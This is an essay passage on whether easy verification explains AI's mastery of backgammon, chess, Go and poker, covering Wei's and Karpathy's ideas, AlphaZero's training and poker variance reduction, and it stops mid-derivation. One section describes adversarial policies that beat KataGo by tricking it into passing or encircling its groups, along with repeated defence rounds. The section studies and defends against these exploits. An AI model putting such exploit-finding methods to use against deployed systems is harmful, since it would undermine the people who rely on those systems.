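# Games, simulators and robots: does ease of verification explain what AI mastered before language models?

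## The claim that checkable tasks fall first, and how a machine practises

In writing about artificial intelligence, verifiability means how objectively, quickly, cheaply and reliably someone can check an attempt at a task, and how finely they can grade it. A finished sudoku is highly verifiable because anyone can check the rows and columns in a minute, but a business strategy is not. Since 2025, several AI researchers have argued that verifiability predicts better than most other properties which tasks AI systems master early and which they master late.

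They had language models mainly in mind, the programs behind chatbots, which were improving fastest at mathematics and programming. The argument can also be compared with AI's earlier record. Between 1992 and 2020, programs reached or passed top human play in backgammon, chess, Go, poker, most Atari video games, StarCraft II and Dota 2, and came close to laboratory accuracy in predicting the shapes of many proteins. Over the same years, robots remained bad at handling cups, towels and other everyday objects. At first sight this record fits the argument, because the rules of a game determine who won, but no such rules determine whether a robot has folded a towel well. It is harder to say whether easy checking was the cause, because games also offer a learning program several other advantages.

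### Two versions of the claim

In his July 2025 essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei starts by observing that some tasks, such as Sudoku, take far more work to solve than to check. Others take about the same work to check as to solve. For example, checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers means adding them again. Still others are harder to check. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a sentence, but finding out whether it does people good would take years. Preparation can make checking easier. An answer key makes a mathematics exam trivial to mark, and a good set of test cases makes a program trivial to check.

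Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training an AI system on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He breaks verifiability into five properties:

- Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is.
- Speed: checking one solution takes a few seconds.
- Scale: many checks can run at once.
- Low noise: the verdict follows the real quality of the solution closely.
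- Continuous reward: the check can rank solutions by how good they are, beyond a bare pass or fail.

Wei uses "proportional" loosely, since he neither defines a unit of verifiability nor plots anything against it. He cites as evidence that most benchmarks (standard tests for comparing AI systems) have been easy to verify and that AI systems have since solved them. He explains this by arguing that a neural network learns through many small corrections, and that quick, clean verdicts allow more corrections with more information in each.

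He also says that progress in the digital world has so far outrun progress in the physical world because iteration is faster. This differs from the five properties, which all describe the check. A robot that needs a minute to fold a towel still needs a minute even if a camera can judge the result in a hundredth of a second.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the idea a second form in *Verifiability*, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted on his weblog on 16 November 2025. Karpathy compares AI with the computing of the 1980s. Programmers then had to write out every step, so the jobs most open to automation were those whose steps someone could specify, such as typing and bookkeeping. A neural network needs an objective instead of steps, so automation now depends on how far a machine can "practice" the task. For this, he says, the environment has to be resettable (a new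 attempt can start), efficient (many attempts are possible) and rewardable (an automatic process scores each attempt). Where these conditions fail, he expects progress to depend on skill that carries over from other training, or on "weaker means like imitation".

In a review of the year, which Willison excerpted in December 2025, Karpathy described training on automatically verifiable rewards, such as those from mathematics and code puzzles, as the new major stage in building language models.

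Karpathy and Wei use "verifiable" for different things. Only the third of Karpathy's conditions concerns checking the result, while the other two concern the environment where practice happens. Wei links the two by treating the ability to verify solutions as equivalent to the ability to create an environment for learning by trial. This nearly holds for a mathematics problem, where an attempt is a piece of text and a new one needs only a blank page, but not for folding a towel, because somebody has to unfold it before the next attempt.

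### How a machine practises

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error, in which attempts that earn more reward become more likely. In noughts and crosses, the state is the pattern of marks on the grid, and an action is placing a mark in an empty square. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. A trial, or episode, is one complete game. The reward is a number given at the end of the game, here 1 for a win and 0 for anything else.

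In 1961 the British researcher Donald Michie and his colleague Roger Chambers built such a learner without a computer. MENACE consisted of 304 matchboxes, one for each position the machine could face on its turn, with rotations and mirror images counted as the same position. Each box held coloured beads, one colour for each possible move. To make a move, the operator found the right box, shook it and played the colour of the bead that rolled to the front. After a win, the operator returned the bead to each box used in the game and added three more of the same colour, or one more after a draw. After a loss, the operator kept the beads, which made the losing moves less likely next time. Michie played the best known strategy against the machine, and after about twenty games the two were drawing consistently, the best result anyone can get against perfect play.

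MENACE gave equal credit to every move in a won game, adding three beads for each, even for a blunder that the opponent had failed to punish. Blunders lose more often than sound moves, so their beads eventually run out, but this takes many games.

A finer method uses an evaluation function, an estimate of how good an unfinished position is. For noughts and crosses this can be a table with one number per position, standing for the chance of winning from there. Won positions get 1, lost and drawn ones 0, and all others start at 0.5. The program usually picks the move that leads to the highest number. Now and then it picks at random, so that it meets positions it would otherwise never see. After each of its usual moves it shifts the number of the earlier position a little towards the number of the later one:

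V(s) ← V(s) + α [V(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the earlier position, s′ the later one, V the number in the table, and α a small fraction that sets the step size.

Suppose α is 0.1, positions A and B both start at 0.5, and the program passes through A, then B, and then wins. In the first game B rises to 0.55, but A doesn't change because the two values were equal. If the second game takes the same path, A rises to 0.505 and B to 0.595. After the third, A is at 0.514 and B at about 0.636. The effect of the win moves back one step per game and is weak at first. A player makes at most five moves in noughts and crosses, so there are few steps to cover. In a game of several hundred moves with one result at the end, this simplest form of the method would need far more games before the result affected the values of the opening moves.

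The result of a finished game never shows which moves were right. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) describes the same limitation in AI-assisted work. In its model, automatic checking lowers the human effort needed for each unit of work, but total effort still grows in proportion to the job, because knowing whether an output is correct does not reveal the correct output. That model is about people who have to specify what they want. In reinforcement learning, the program instead tries many moves and keeps those that tend to win, so the value of a check depends on how many trials the program can run.

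Backgammon gave an early comparison between practice and copying. Gerald Tesauro, a researcher at IBM, trained a program named Neurogammon on the records of 400 games he had played against himself, with his own move in each position as the correct answer. It won a computer tournament in 1989 and played like an intermediate human. His next program, TD-Gammon (1992), learned by reinforcement from games against itself (self-play). It used the kind of update shown above, but with a neural network in place of the table, because backgammon has about 10²⁰ positions, too many to list. It played at the level of a world-class tournament player. Both programs played under the same exact rules, but only TD-Gammon used them to learn from results. This supports Karpathy's low ranking of imitation, but only imperfectly, because the programs also differed in design and TD-Gammon reused the description of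 the board that Tesauro had designed by hand for Neurogammon.

### Four things under one word

A program that plays noughts and crosses against itself on a computer has four advantages, and the word "verifiable" tends to run them together:

- An outcome check, a procedure that tells how well an attempt went.
- A simulator, a program that reproduces the task's rules or physics, so that trials run in software and a reset (putting the task back to its starting state) costs almost nothing.
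- Frequent reward. Researchers call reward dense when it comes often along the way, and sparse when it comes rarely or only at the end. Noughts and crosses has sparse reward, but its games are so short that this does little harm.
- A low price per trial, counting time, money, wear on equipment and human attention.

The outcome of every MENACE game could be fully checked, but the games were slow to play. If a game with matchboxes takes two minutes, a million games take nearly four years without a break. A computer can play a million games in a short time with the same rules, the same check on the outcome, and the same reward at the same point in each game.

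Essays are the opposite case. A language model can write thousands quickly, with nothing to reset between attempts, but readers disagree about which are good, and Wei points out that checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. His example of an easy check is a website like Instagram. Any layperson can quickly tell whether it works, but a team of engineers needs years to write the code, so a machine can't feasibly practise by building whole sites.

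A simulator can restore an untidy virtual kitchen instantly, but somebody still has to define "tidy" before software can check the outcome. When the goal is clear, a simulator makes that check much easier to build. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of roughly 150 ways to score robot behaviour, lists true-or-false tests of a task's final state, such as those in the robot benchmarks LIBERO and CALVIN, as available only in simulation. These tests require the position of every object, which a simulator holds in memory but a physical robot has to infer from cameras and other imperfect sensors. Moving a task into software can therefore improve the check, the resets and the cost of each trial together, which makes it hard to credit any success that follows to one of them alone.

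Frequent reward can also come without a dependable outcome check. In reward sketching, a person watches a recording of a robot and draws a curve between 0 and 1 to show how far the task has progressed at each moment. A model trained on a small set of these curves then scores every moment of a much larger collection of recordings, but each score is an estimate of a person's impression.

Wan and colleagues give four reasons why physical tasks are hard to check, which affect different advantages in the list. Robots must judge success from imperfect sensors, which weakens the outcome check. Testing a policy takes real time on a real robot, so trials are slow. Feedback often has to come before the task ends, because one wrong action can ruin the attempt or break the hardware. Performance also varies by degree in progress, safety and quality of movement, so a yes-or-no verdict leaves out much of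 what matters. Better cameras would help robots judge success but do little to speed up trials.

The survey's main conclusion is that scores which are easy to get, early and frequent are weaker evidence that the robot really did the task, while stronger evidence, such as a person's judgement, is rare and takes a lot of effort to get. Wan and colleagues reach this by comparing four families of method, so it is a broad pattern, not a measured curve. This trade-off doesn't apply to the final position of a board game, because the rules define what winning is. A program that applies the rules of noughts and crosses correctly cannot be wrong about who won, however fast it runs. Whether a towel is folded, by contrast, doesn't depend on the check, so the check can be wrong. The difference is smaller in the middle of a game, because the numbers for positions A and B were also estimates, and they started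 as guesses.

### The landmarks, 1992 to 2020

The table lists the best-known results and the source of the score in each. The dates for chess, Atari and Go come from Plaat's *Learning to Play* (2020), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games.

| Year | Task | Result | What supplied the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Backgammon | TD-Gammon plays at the level of world-class humans | The rules |
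| 1997 | Chess | Deep Blue beats world champion Garry Kasparov | The rules |
| 2013 | Atari video games | A neural network learns to play from the pixels on the screen | Points in the game |
| 2016 | Go | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, a top professional, 4–1 | The rules |
| 2017 | Poker (two players, no betting limit) | Libratus beats four professionals | Chips won over many hands |
| 2019 | Dota 2 | OpenAI Five beats the reigning world champions | The game's victory condition |
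| 2019 | StarCraft II | AlphaStar reaches Grandmaster, the top league | The game's victory condition |
| 2020 | Protein structures | AlphaFold 2 comes close to experimental accuracy for many proteins | Comparison with structures measured in laboratories |

Ease of checking the outcome cannot explain the whole order in which machines mastered these games. In 1997 the rules of Go were as exact as those of chess, and a computer could apply them as fast, yet the Go match came nineteen years after the chess match. The methods also varied, and Plaat describes the techniques behind chess, Atari and Go as surprisingly diverse. Deep Blue belongs to a line of programs, going back to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing, that look ahead through possible moves and score the positions they reach. It used the rules of chess to generate future positions, which mattered at least as much as using them to decide who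 had won.

Researchers chose games partly because a game comes with its own score. Wei makes the same point about benchmarks in general, writing that those without an objective, fast, scalable and low-noise check would struggle to become popular. The record therefore contains few hard-to-check tasks that people put comparable effort into, and it is not enough to prove that such tasks would have remained unsolved with the same effort.

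## Chess in 1997 and Go in 2016

The outcome of a game can be checked as exactly in Go as in chess, so something else must explain why Go took nineteen years longer. Players see the whole board in both games, so hidden information cannot be the reason. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue won in May 1997, and AlphaGo, built by the London company DeepMind, won in March 2016. The two chose their moves by very different methods.

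### How a chess program looks ahead

A classical chess program has two parts: a search, which generates future positions, and an evaluation function, which scores the positions where the search stops. The scores are usually in pawns, and positive numbers favour the program. To choose a move, the program uses minimax, which assumes that the program will always pick the highest score available and that its opponent will always pick the lowest.

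Suppose the program has two moves, A and B, and looks one reply ahead. The opponent has two answers to A, leading to positions worth +1 and +3 to the program. The opponent would choose the first, so A is worth +1. The first answer to B leads to −2. B therefore cannot be worth more than −2, whatever the other answers are, so the program drops it without generating them. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, gives the same choice as the full search.

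How much the program can skip depends on the order in which it examines moves. If it had started with B, it would have had nothing to compare the −2 with and would have searched every answer to B. A chess player typically has about 35 legal moves, so there are about 35⁴, or 1.5 million, sequences of four moves, counting each player's turn as one move. With perfect ordering, alpha-beta scores only about 2,450 of the final positions. Real programs estimate a good order, often by running a shallower search first.

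The evaluation function is a weighted sum. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the version in Stockfish, a leading chess program. People chose the features, such as each side's pieces, pawn structure and king safety, and set the weights partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning. Traditionally, a rook is worth five pawns and a knight three, so a player who has won a rook for a knight is two pawns ahead. If that player's king is exposed, the program might subtract half a pawn, for a score of +1.5. The sum is misleading in the middle of an exchange, such as when a queen has just taken a pawn and is about to be captured, so the program plays out pending captures before computing the sum.

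### Deep Blue did not learn from its results

Deep Blue ran this recipe on 480 custom chips, which searched about 200 million positions a second on average. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed the chips, recalls in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (1999) that one of his original goals was to see what would happen if a good chess machine ran about a thousand times faster. Kasparov beat an earlier version 4–2 in 1996 and lost the 1997 rematch 3½–2½.

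Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), who designed Deep Blue, attribute its success to its speed, its deeper search of promising lines, a complex evaluation function and a database of grandmaster games. They had set out to put every evaluation term they could find in chess books onto the chip, along with terms for every known weakness of computer players. They do not list learning from the results of Deep Blue's own games among the main factors.

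In Karpathy's scheme, Deep Blue belongs with the older kind of computing, in which people specify what the machine should do. Wei's law is about how easily an AI system can be trained on a task, and most of Deep Blue's skill didn't come from training, so its victory is weak evidence for the law.

Other chess programs did learn from outcomes, and they stayed weaker. In their review of this work, Silver and colleagues describe three that used forms of the step-by-step value update that TD-Gammon used in backgammon:

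- NeuroChess (1995) judged positions with a neural network that took 175 hand-chosen features as input. It won 13% of its games against the ordinary program GnuChess, with a search only two moves deep.
- KnightCap (2000) reached the level of a human master after training against a strong computer opponent, but its programmers had set the starting values of the pieces by hand.
- Giraffe (2015) learned from self-play and played about as well as an international master, the rank below grandmaster.

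All three programs could check the outcome of a game exactly, as any other chess program could, but they were slow. A neural network takes much longer to score a position than a hand-written sum does, so the program can examine fewer positions in the same time. For two decades, the network's better judgement did not make up for the lost depth. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Giraffe was a master's thesis and Deep Blue was a multi-year project at IBM. Even so, these programs show that an exact check did not by itself make learning the best way to play chess.

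### Why the recipe failed in Go

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. Stones never move, a player captures a group by surrounding it, and the winner is the player who controls more of the board. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016), which introduced AlphaGo, gives two reasons why the game was so hard for computers: the number of possible continuations is enormous, and positions and moves are difficult to judge.

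A Go player has about 250 legal moves in a typical position, so there are 250⁴, or about 3.9 billion, four-move sequences, some 2,600 times as many as in chess. At Deep Blue's speed, searching every four-move sequence would take less than a hundredth of a second in chess and about twenty seconds in Go.

Judging positions is harder to put in numbers. In chess, counting the pieces gives a rough idea of who is ahead. In Go every stone is alike, most are still on the board in the middle of the game, and a player can be winning comfortably with fewer of them. The player's position depends on which groups will survive, which can depend on stones on the far side of the board and may not become clear for another fifty moves.

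A rough calculation shows how much Go's larger number of possible moves limited search. In three minutes, the average time for a move in a tournament game, Deep Blue could examine about 36 billion positions. Without pruning, that covers nearly seven moves ahead in chess but between four and five in Go. To look as far ahead in Go, the machine would have had to be about 700,000 times faster. If computers doubled in speed every two years, they became only about 700 times faster between 1997 and 2016, so faster chips alone would not have closed the gap. But losing two or three moves of depth doesn't seem enough to reduce a machine from world-champion level to amateur level.

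Later programs suggest that judgement was the bigger obstacle. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) estimates that the neural network in KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, plays about as well as one of the hundred best players in Europe when it chooses moves without look-ahead. So a program with good enough judgement can play strong Go without searching. This evidence is imperfect because the network ranks moves as well as judging positions, which also reduces the number of moves worth considering. KataGo also learned that ranking by copying the results of its own searches, so its instant judgement comes partly from search.

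### Monte Carlo tree search

The first large advance, in 2006, was a way to avoid judging unfinished positions. A program that can't evaluate a position can still play random moves for both sides until the board is full, then apply the rules to see who won. One random game is almost no evidence of who is ahead, but if Black wins 560 out of 1,000, the position probably favours Black.

Monte Carlo tree search uses such games to decide where to look next. Starting from the current position, it repeats four steps thousands of times:

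1. Walk down the tree of positions examined so far, choosing a move at each one.
2. On reaching a position that is not in the tree, add it.
3. Play random moves from there to the end of the game.
4. Add the result to the record of every position along the path.

The walk in step 1 has to balance moves that have done well against moves that the program has hardly tried. A common rule is to pick the move with the highest value of

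w/n + c √(ln N / n)

Here n is the number of times the program has tried the move, w the number of wins that followed, N the total number of visits to the position, and c a constant. Suppose N is 100 and c is 1. Move A has won 33 of 60 games and move B 20 of 40. A scores 0.55 + 0.28 = 0.83, and B scores 0.50 + 0.34 = 0.84. The program tries B next because it has tried B less often, even though A has the better record. Over many repetitions the good moves get most of the visits, and the program then plays the move it visited most.

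Plaat, who had grown up with minimax, says this upset the field's view of the world. Minimax tried every move because a harmless-looking move may conceal a strong attack. The new method deliberately skips moves, yet it worked much better in Go.

Monte Carlo tree search is the part of Go's history that best supports the claim about verification. A program can play thousands of random games to the end before each move, which turns an exact check on finished games into a rough check on unfinished ones without a human having to define a good position. But a position that wins against random play may lose to one good reply, which random play rarely finds. In Go, progress stalled for years around the level of a strong amateur. In chess, Silver and colleagues report that programs using traditional Monte Carlo tree search were much weaker than those using alpha-beta. Both games have an exact check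 on the result, yet the same method gave a large gain in Go and nothing useful in chess.

### AlphaGo and its successors

AlphaGo kept the tree search and added two neural networks to guide it. The policy network gives each legal move on a board a probability, so the search concentrates on a few promising moves out of 250. The value network estimates who will win from a given board, so the search no longer depends on random games alone.

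DeepMind trained the policy network in two stages. It first learned to predict strong human players' moves from records of their games, which is imitation learning. Then it played against earlier versions of itself, and training made the moves from won games more likely.

The value network needed positions labelled with the eventual winner. Training it on complete human games worked poorly because successive positions differ by one stone and share the same result, so the network memorised the games instead of learning to judge positions. DeepMind instead generated about 30 million games of self-play and took a single position from each. This was possible only because each game took very little computation to play.

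AlphaGo began with human games, so its victory over Lee Sedol does not show what practice can do alone. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play with only the rules, and won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*). The researchers also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network did, but lost to it. This comparison is cleaner than the one between Neurogammon and TD-Gammon because both networks had the same design, and it supports Karpathy's view that imitation is the weaker method where practice is possible.

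AlphaZero, later in 2017, applied nearly the same method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. Its single network outputs p, a probability for each move, and v, an estimate of the final result between −1 (loss) and +1 (win). Before each move in training, it ran 800 steps of tree search, favouring moves with few visits, a high p and a high v. It evaluated new positions with v instead of playing random games from them. The share of visits each move received, π, is usually a better guide to good moves than p because it reflects the search's look-ahead. AlphaZero picked moves for both sides in proportion to π until the game ended and the rules determined the result z (+1, 0 or −1).

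Training then adjusted the network's parameters, θ, to make this quantity smaller for the positions in the games:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result. If v was 0.2 in a game the player went on to win, the term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second term penalises differences between the network's move probabilities, p, and the share of visits the search gave each move. If p gives three moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but the search spent 10%, 80% and 10% of its visits on them, the term is about 1.19. If training shifts p to 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, it falls to about 0.68. The third term keeps the parameters small, which discourages memorising.

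The first term turns a final result into a judgement of positions in the middle of the game. As with MENACE's beads, every position in a game gets the same credit, which is crude for a single game, but the errors cancel out over enough games. If the player to move wins 60% of the games that pass through positions of a certain kind and loses the rest, the v that minimizes the average squared error is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2, a fair estimate of how good such positions are.

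Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, and almost none of those in the middle of a game ever comes up again. A table like the one for noughts and crosses would stay empty, so the network has to learn about kinds of positions, treating similar ones alike. It also learns what happens when the current player plays itself, which may differ from what would happen against another opponent.

The rules give only one result per game, but the second term uses the search to give the network a target at every move. AlphaZero thus turned a sparse reward into dense feedback without anyone adding intermediate rewards by hand. It could do this because a program that knows the rules can look ahead from any position without error. A robot cannot look ahead this reliably unless it has a good model of the physical world.

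In 100-game matches at one minute a move, AlphaZero beat Stockfish at chess with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. It beat the shogi program Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses, and it won 60 of 100 Go games against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. In chess, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish 70 million. This gap shows how much good evaluation of positions can reduce search, but it doesn't measure efficiency, because the programs ran on different hardware and one evaluation by AlphaZero takes far more arithmetic than one by Stockfish. Critics objected that Stockfish had only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions and a fixed time for each move. DeepMind later ran a 1,000-game match under conditions closer to a tournament, and AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6.

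Deep Blue beat the best human at chess in 1997 with knowledge that people had written down. AlphaZero, which learned chess from results, starting from nothing, did not overtake the best hand-built engines until 2017. AlphaGo Zero passed the best Go players in the same year. Learning from outcomes therefore reached the top in both games in the same year, which fits Wei's law better than the nineteen-year gap between the famous matches does. It doesn't explain why both games had to wait until then.

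### Did Go wait for faster computers?

A rival explanation is that programs could not master Go until suitable hardware and deep neural networks were available. The learning method already existed, since TD-Gammon had learned backgammon from self-play in 1992. According to Plaat, most computer games researchers thought neural networks were too slow and inaccurate to be useful, and many master's theses had confirmed this. In 2013 graphics processors enabled a network to learn Atari games from the screen, and within about two years DeepMind had combined such networks with Monte Carlo tree search. Experts had expected grandmaster-strength Go programs to be at least ten years away.

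The amount of computing involved supports this account. AlphaZero used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate its games and 64 newer ones to train its networks. KataGo needed far less. After 513 days of work on a single V100, a graphics processor from 2017, it could already beat two strong Go programs, including ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four top professionals. A V100 can do about 14 trillion operations a second, while ASCI Red, the fastest supercomputer of 1997, did about one trillion. Even if both ran at full speed, ASCI Red would have needed nearly twenty years to do that much training.

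That estimate also shows that hardware can't be the whole explanation. KataGo's improved methods cut the computation needed for training by several orders of magnitude compared with earlier programs such as ELF OpenGo, and nobody knew these methods in 1997. The 2006 advance was a new search method that made better use of existing machines. So when programs mastered Go depended on chips, networks and search methods together. Being able to check exactly who won made this kind of training possible, but for decades nobody had a machine that could learn much from millions of game results.

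### Beating KataGo with bad Go

Wang and colleagues tested whether a program that has an exact check and plays millions of games can still have serious weaknesses. They froze KataGo and trained opponents solely to beat it, learning only from the attacker's own moves. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see inside it. It started from random play and faced stronger versions of KataGo as it improved.

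One attacking program won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, though it was trained with only 0.13% as much computation as KataGo. It left scattered stones in KataGo's territory and tricked KataGo into passing, which ended the game. Human players would agree that such stones are dead and remove them before counting, but the rules KataGo had trained under score the board as it stands, so the attacker won. The result of a Go game can be checked exactly only once players have agreed on a set of rules, and the rules that suit a computer differ slightly from human custom.

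Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing too early and trained a new attacker, which found a much deeper weakness. The attacker lets KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe until the attacker is one move from capturing all of it. This cyclic attack won over 97% of games when KataGo searched enough to be superhuman, and 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions a move. The attacker itself loses to amateurs. Human experts can learn the attack and use it without a computer. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the research project's website, reports that it also works against other top programs, including Leela Zero and FineArt.

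Here a beginner-level player beats a program that no human can beat in a normal game, which goes beyond the trouble that chess and Go players often have with an opponent's style. Self-play is probably the reason. MENACE added beads for blunders that its opponent failed to punish, and a program that plays against itself can keep a blind spot in the same way. If both copies evaluate the ring as safe, neither attacks it, so it survives and the result seems to confirm the evaluation. Every game is scored correctly under the rules, but that doesn't fix the error if the program never plays the games that would expose it.

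KataGo's developers have been trying to repair this since December 2022 by starting a small share of the training games, 0.08% at first and later a few tenths of a percent, from positions that already contain rings. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested the repaired networks and two defences of their own in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The repaired KataGo never lost to the original attacker. But after further training against the repaired version, using 8% as much computing as the defence had, the same attacker won 92% of its games with a slight variation of its old method.

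For one of their own defences, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which KataGo trained against the latest attacker, and then the attacker trained against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo beat all the attackers it had trained against, but it lost to the last attacker in the series and to a new one. The table gives the attackers' win rates. The 27% figure comes from the companion page *Beyond the Board*, and the 4% figure from another, *Iterated adversarial training*. "Search" is the number of positions KataGo examined for each move, and about 64 is enough for superhuman play against ordinary opponents.

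| KataGo version | Attack | Search | Attacker wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023, trained on ring positions | "Gift": KataGo gives away two stones for nothing | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023, trained on ring positions | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, trained on ring positions | New ring attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024, with more such positions | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
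| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Last attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Newly trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Newly trained ring attack | 4,096 | 4% |

More search usually helps KataGo, and the defences made attacks harder than before, when the original attacker won 97% of games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions a move. But none of the defended versions was safe. Humans see the different rings as much alike and find them equally easy to answer, while KataGo seems to learn each variation separately.

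Their other defence tested whether the weakness came from the type of network. The vulnerable programs all used convolutional networks, which combine information from small patches of the board and so might have trouble recognising a ring that closes on itself. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program on a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. It reached professional level, but ring attacks still beat it. This leaves self-play as the most likely cause, though they inferred this only by ruling out an alternative.

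This failure is not inevitable, because an idealised form of self-play provably arrives at a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Real programs play a tiny fraction of the possible games, mostly against opponents similar to themselves, and the guarantee does not cover them. Deep Blue's designers instead wrote evaluation terms by hand for the weaknesses they knew about, aiming for a machine with very few weaknesses, all of them hard to exploit.

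These results are evidence against a strong reading of Wei's law, in which a task that is easy to verify gets solved completely, but not against a weaker reading, since KataGo still plays far above human level in normal games. Easy verification also helped to expose the fault. Each attacker learned from the same exact rules as KataGo, with a fraction of the compute, and the weakness appeared as soon as KataGo faced a different kind of opponent. KataGo's training games lacked variety, which a better way of checking results would not have provided.

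The newest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. KataGo's developers were still asking volunteers to donate computing time for further training in the notes for version 1.16.5, released in May 2026, so later networks have had two more years of training. But earlier networks had also grown stronger and learned from known attacks, and newly trained attackers still beat them.

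## Poker: checking skill when luck decides each hand

The rules of poker determine who won a hand as exactly as the rules of Go determine who won a game. But the weaker player often wins, because a beginner holding two aces usually beats a professional holding a seven and a two. Checking who won a hand can therefore be a very poor way to measure skill.

Most of the research concerns heads-up (two-player) Texas hold'em. Each player has two private cards, and five shared cards appear face up in three stages. The players bet before the first shared cards and after each stage. A player facing a bet can match it, raise it or fold, which gives up the hand. If nobody folds, the better five-card hand wins the pot. In limit hold'em every bet has a fixed size, while in no-limit a player may bet everything they have. Researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand. The big blind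 is the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand. Professionals regard 50 mbb a hand as a sizable edge, and a player who folds every hand loses 750.

### How many hands a test needs

Suppose one player wins μ mbb a hand on average. Single hands scatter widely around that average, and the standard deviation, σ, measures how widely. Averaging over n independent hands shrinks the scatter to σ/√n, because good and bad luck partly cancel. To count as significant at the usual 95% level, the edge has to be at least z = 1.96 times this remaining scatter:

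μ = zσ/√n, so n = (zσ/μ)²

A published match supplies a value for σ. Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017), in *DeepStack*, report that their program of that name won 492 ± 220 mbb a hand over 44,852 hands against professionals, where ±220 marks the 95% interval. The scatter of the average is therefore 220/1.96, or about 112. Multiplying by √44,852 gives a σ of about 23,800 mbb, or 24 big blinds on a single hand. To detect an edge of 50 mbb, a test then needs

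n = (1.96 × 23,800 / 50)² ≈ 870,000 hands.

In that match, a human and the program together spent an average of about 45 seconds thinking per hand. At that pace, 870,000 hands would take one person nearly four years of eight-hour days. Even that number of hands is optimistic, because if the true edge is exactly 50 mbb, the measured average will fall short of the threshold about half the time. Raising the chance of detection to 80% means replacing 1.96 with 2.8, which doubles the number of hands.

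In 2015, four professionals beat a program called Claudico by 91 mbb a hand over 80,000 hands. Poker players consider that a huge margin, but Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *AIVAT*, judged the result to be only on the edge of statistical significance. With a σ of 23,800 mbb, the 95% interval would be ±165 mbb, wider than the margin itself. σ varies with how boldly people bet and how many chips they have. In test games between programs with half as many chips per big blind as in the DeepStack match, Burch and colleagues measured a σ of about 13 big blinds, which would make the interval about ±90 mbb.

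### Taking luck out of the score

AIVAT, a method by Burch and colleagues, corrects the score of each hand for luck. It requires a rough estimate of each situation's value and the exact probabilities with which at least one player, in practice the program, chooses its actions.

Suppose the program's estimate, averaged over every card that could come next, is that it will win 200 chips. The card that arrives raises the estimate to 500, so AIVAT subtracts 300 from the final result. In general the correction is

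E[u(a)] − u(o)

where u(o) is the estimated value after the event that happened, and E[u(a)] is the average estimate over all the events that could have happened. AIVAT treats the program's own random choices, such as whether to bluff, in the same way. It also uses the fact that opponents cannot see the program's cards and would have acted the same way whatever it held. So it averages the result over all the hands the program might have held, weighted by how likely the program was to have played each of them that way.

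The correction averages zero even when the estimates are poor, because the probabilities are exact. The score is therefore unbiased, so no player gains or loses from the correction in the long run, and a player cannot improve the score by adapting to the method. Poor estimates only make the score noisier. In a tiny version of poker with near-perfect estimates, AIVAT removed 99.8% of the standard deviation. In no-limit hold'em, with crude estimates, it removed about 68%, so the same precision takes roughly a tenth as many hands.

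DeepStack's own estimates were better, and Moravčík and colleagues report that they reduced σ by 85%. The number of hands needed is proportional to the square of σ, so it falls to 0.15² = 0.0225 of its former size, and the 870,000 hands become about 20,000, or about 44 times fewer. The intervals for the whole match shrank from ±220 to ±40, which implies a smaller reduction, to about 30 times fewer hands.

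The best-placed professional, Martin Sturc, won 515 mbb a hand from DeepStack over 3,000 hands, ten times what professionals consider a sizable edge. By AIVAT's estimate, however, DeepStack was ahead of him by 70 ± 119 mbb a hand. His winnings came mostly from luck, and 3,000 hands were still too few to tell who was better.

### What perfect play looks like with three cards

However precisely a program's score against certain opponents is measured, another opponent could do much better against it, as KataGo's losses to weak attackers showed. Poker researchers have a second measure that addresses this, which is easier to follow in a toy game invented by the mathematician Harold Kuhn.

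Kuhn poker uses a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put one chip in the pot and take one card. Player 1 either checks, which means betting nothing, or bets one chip. After a bet, player 2 folds or calls, which means matching the bet. After a check, player 2 can check too or bet one chip. If player 2 bets, player 1 calls or folds. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

Player 1 would like to bet with the king. If player 1 bet only with the king, though, player 2 would fold every queen and the king would earn little. So player 1 should sometimes bluff by betting with the jack. Let p be the share of player 1's bets that are bluffs when player 2 holds the queen. Folding costs player 2 one chip. Calling wins two chips against a jack and loses two against a king, so it is worth

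2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2

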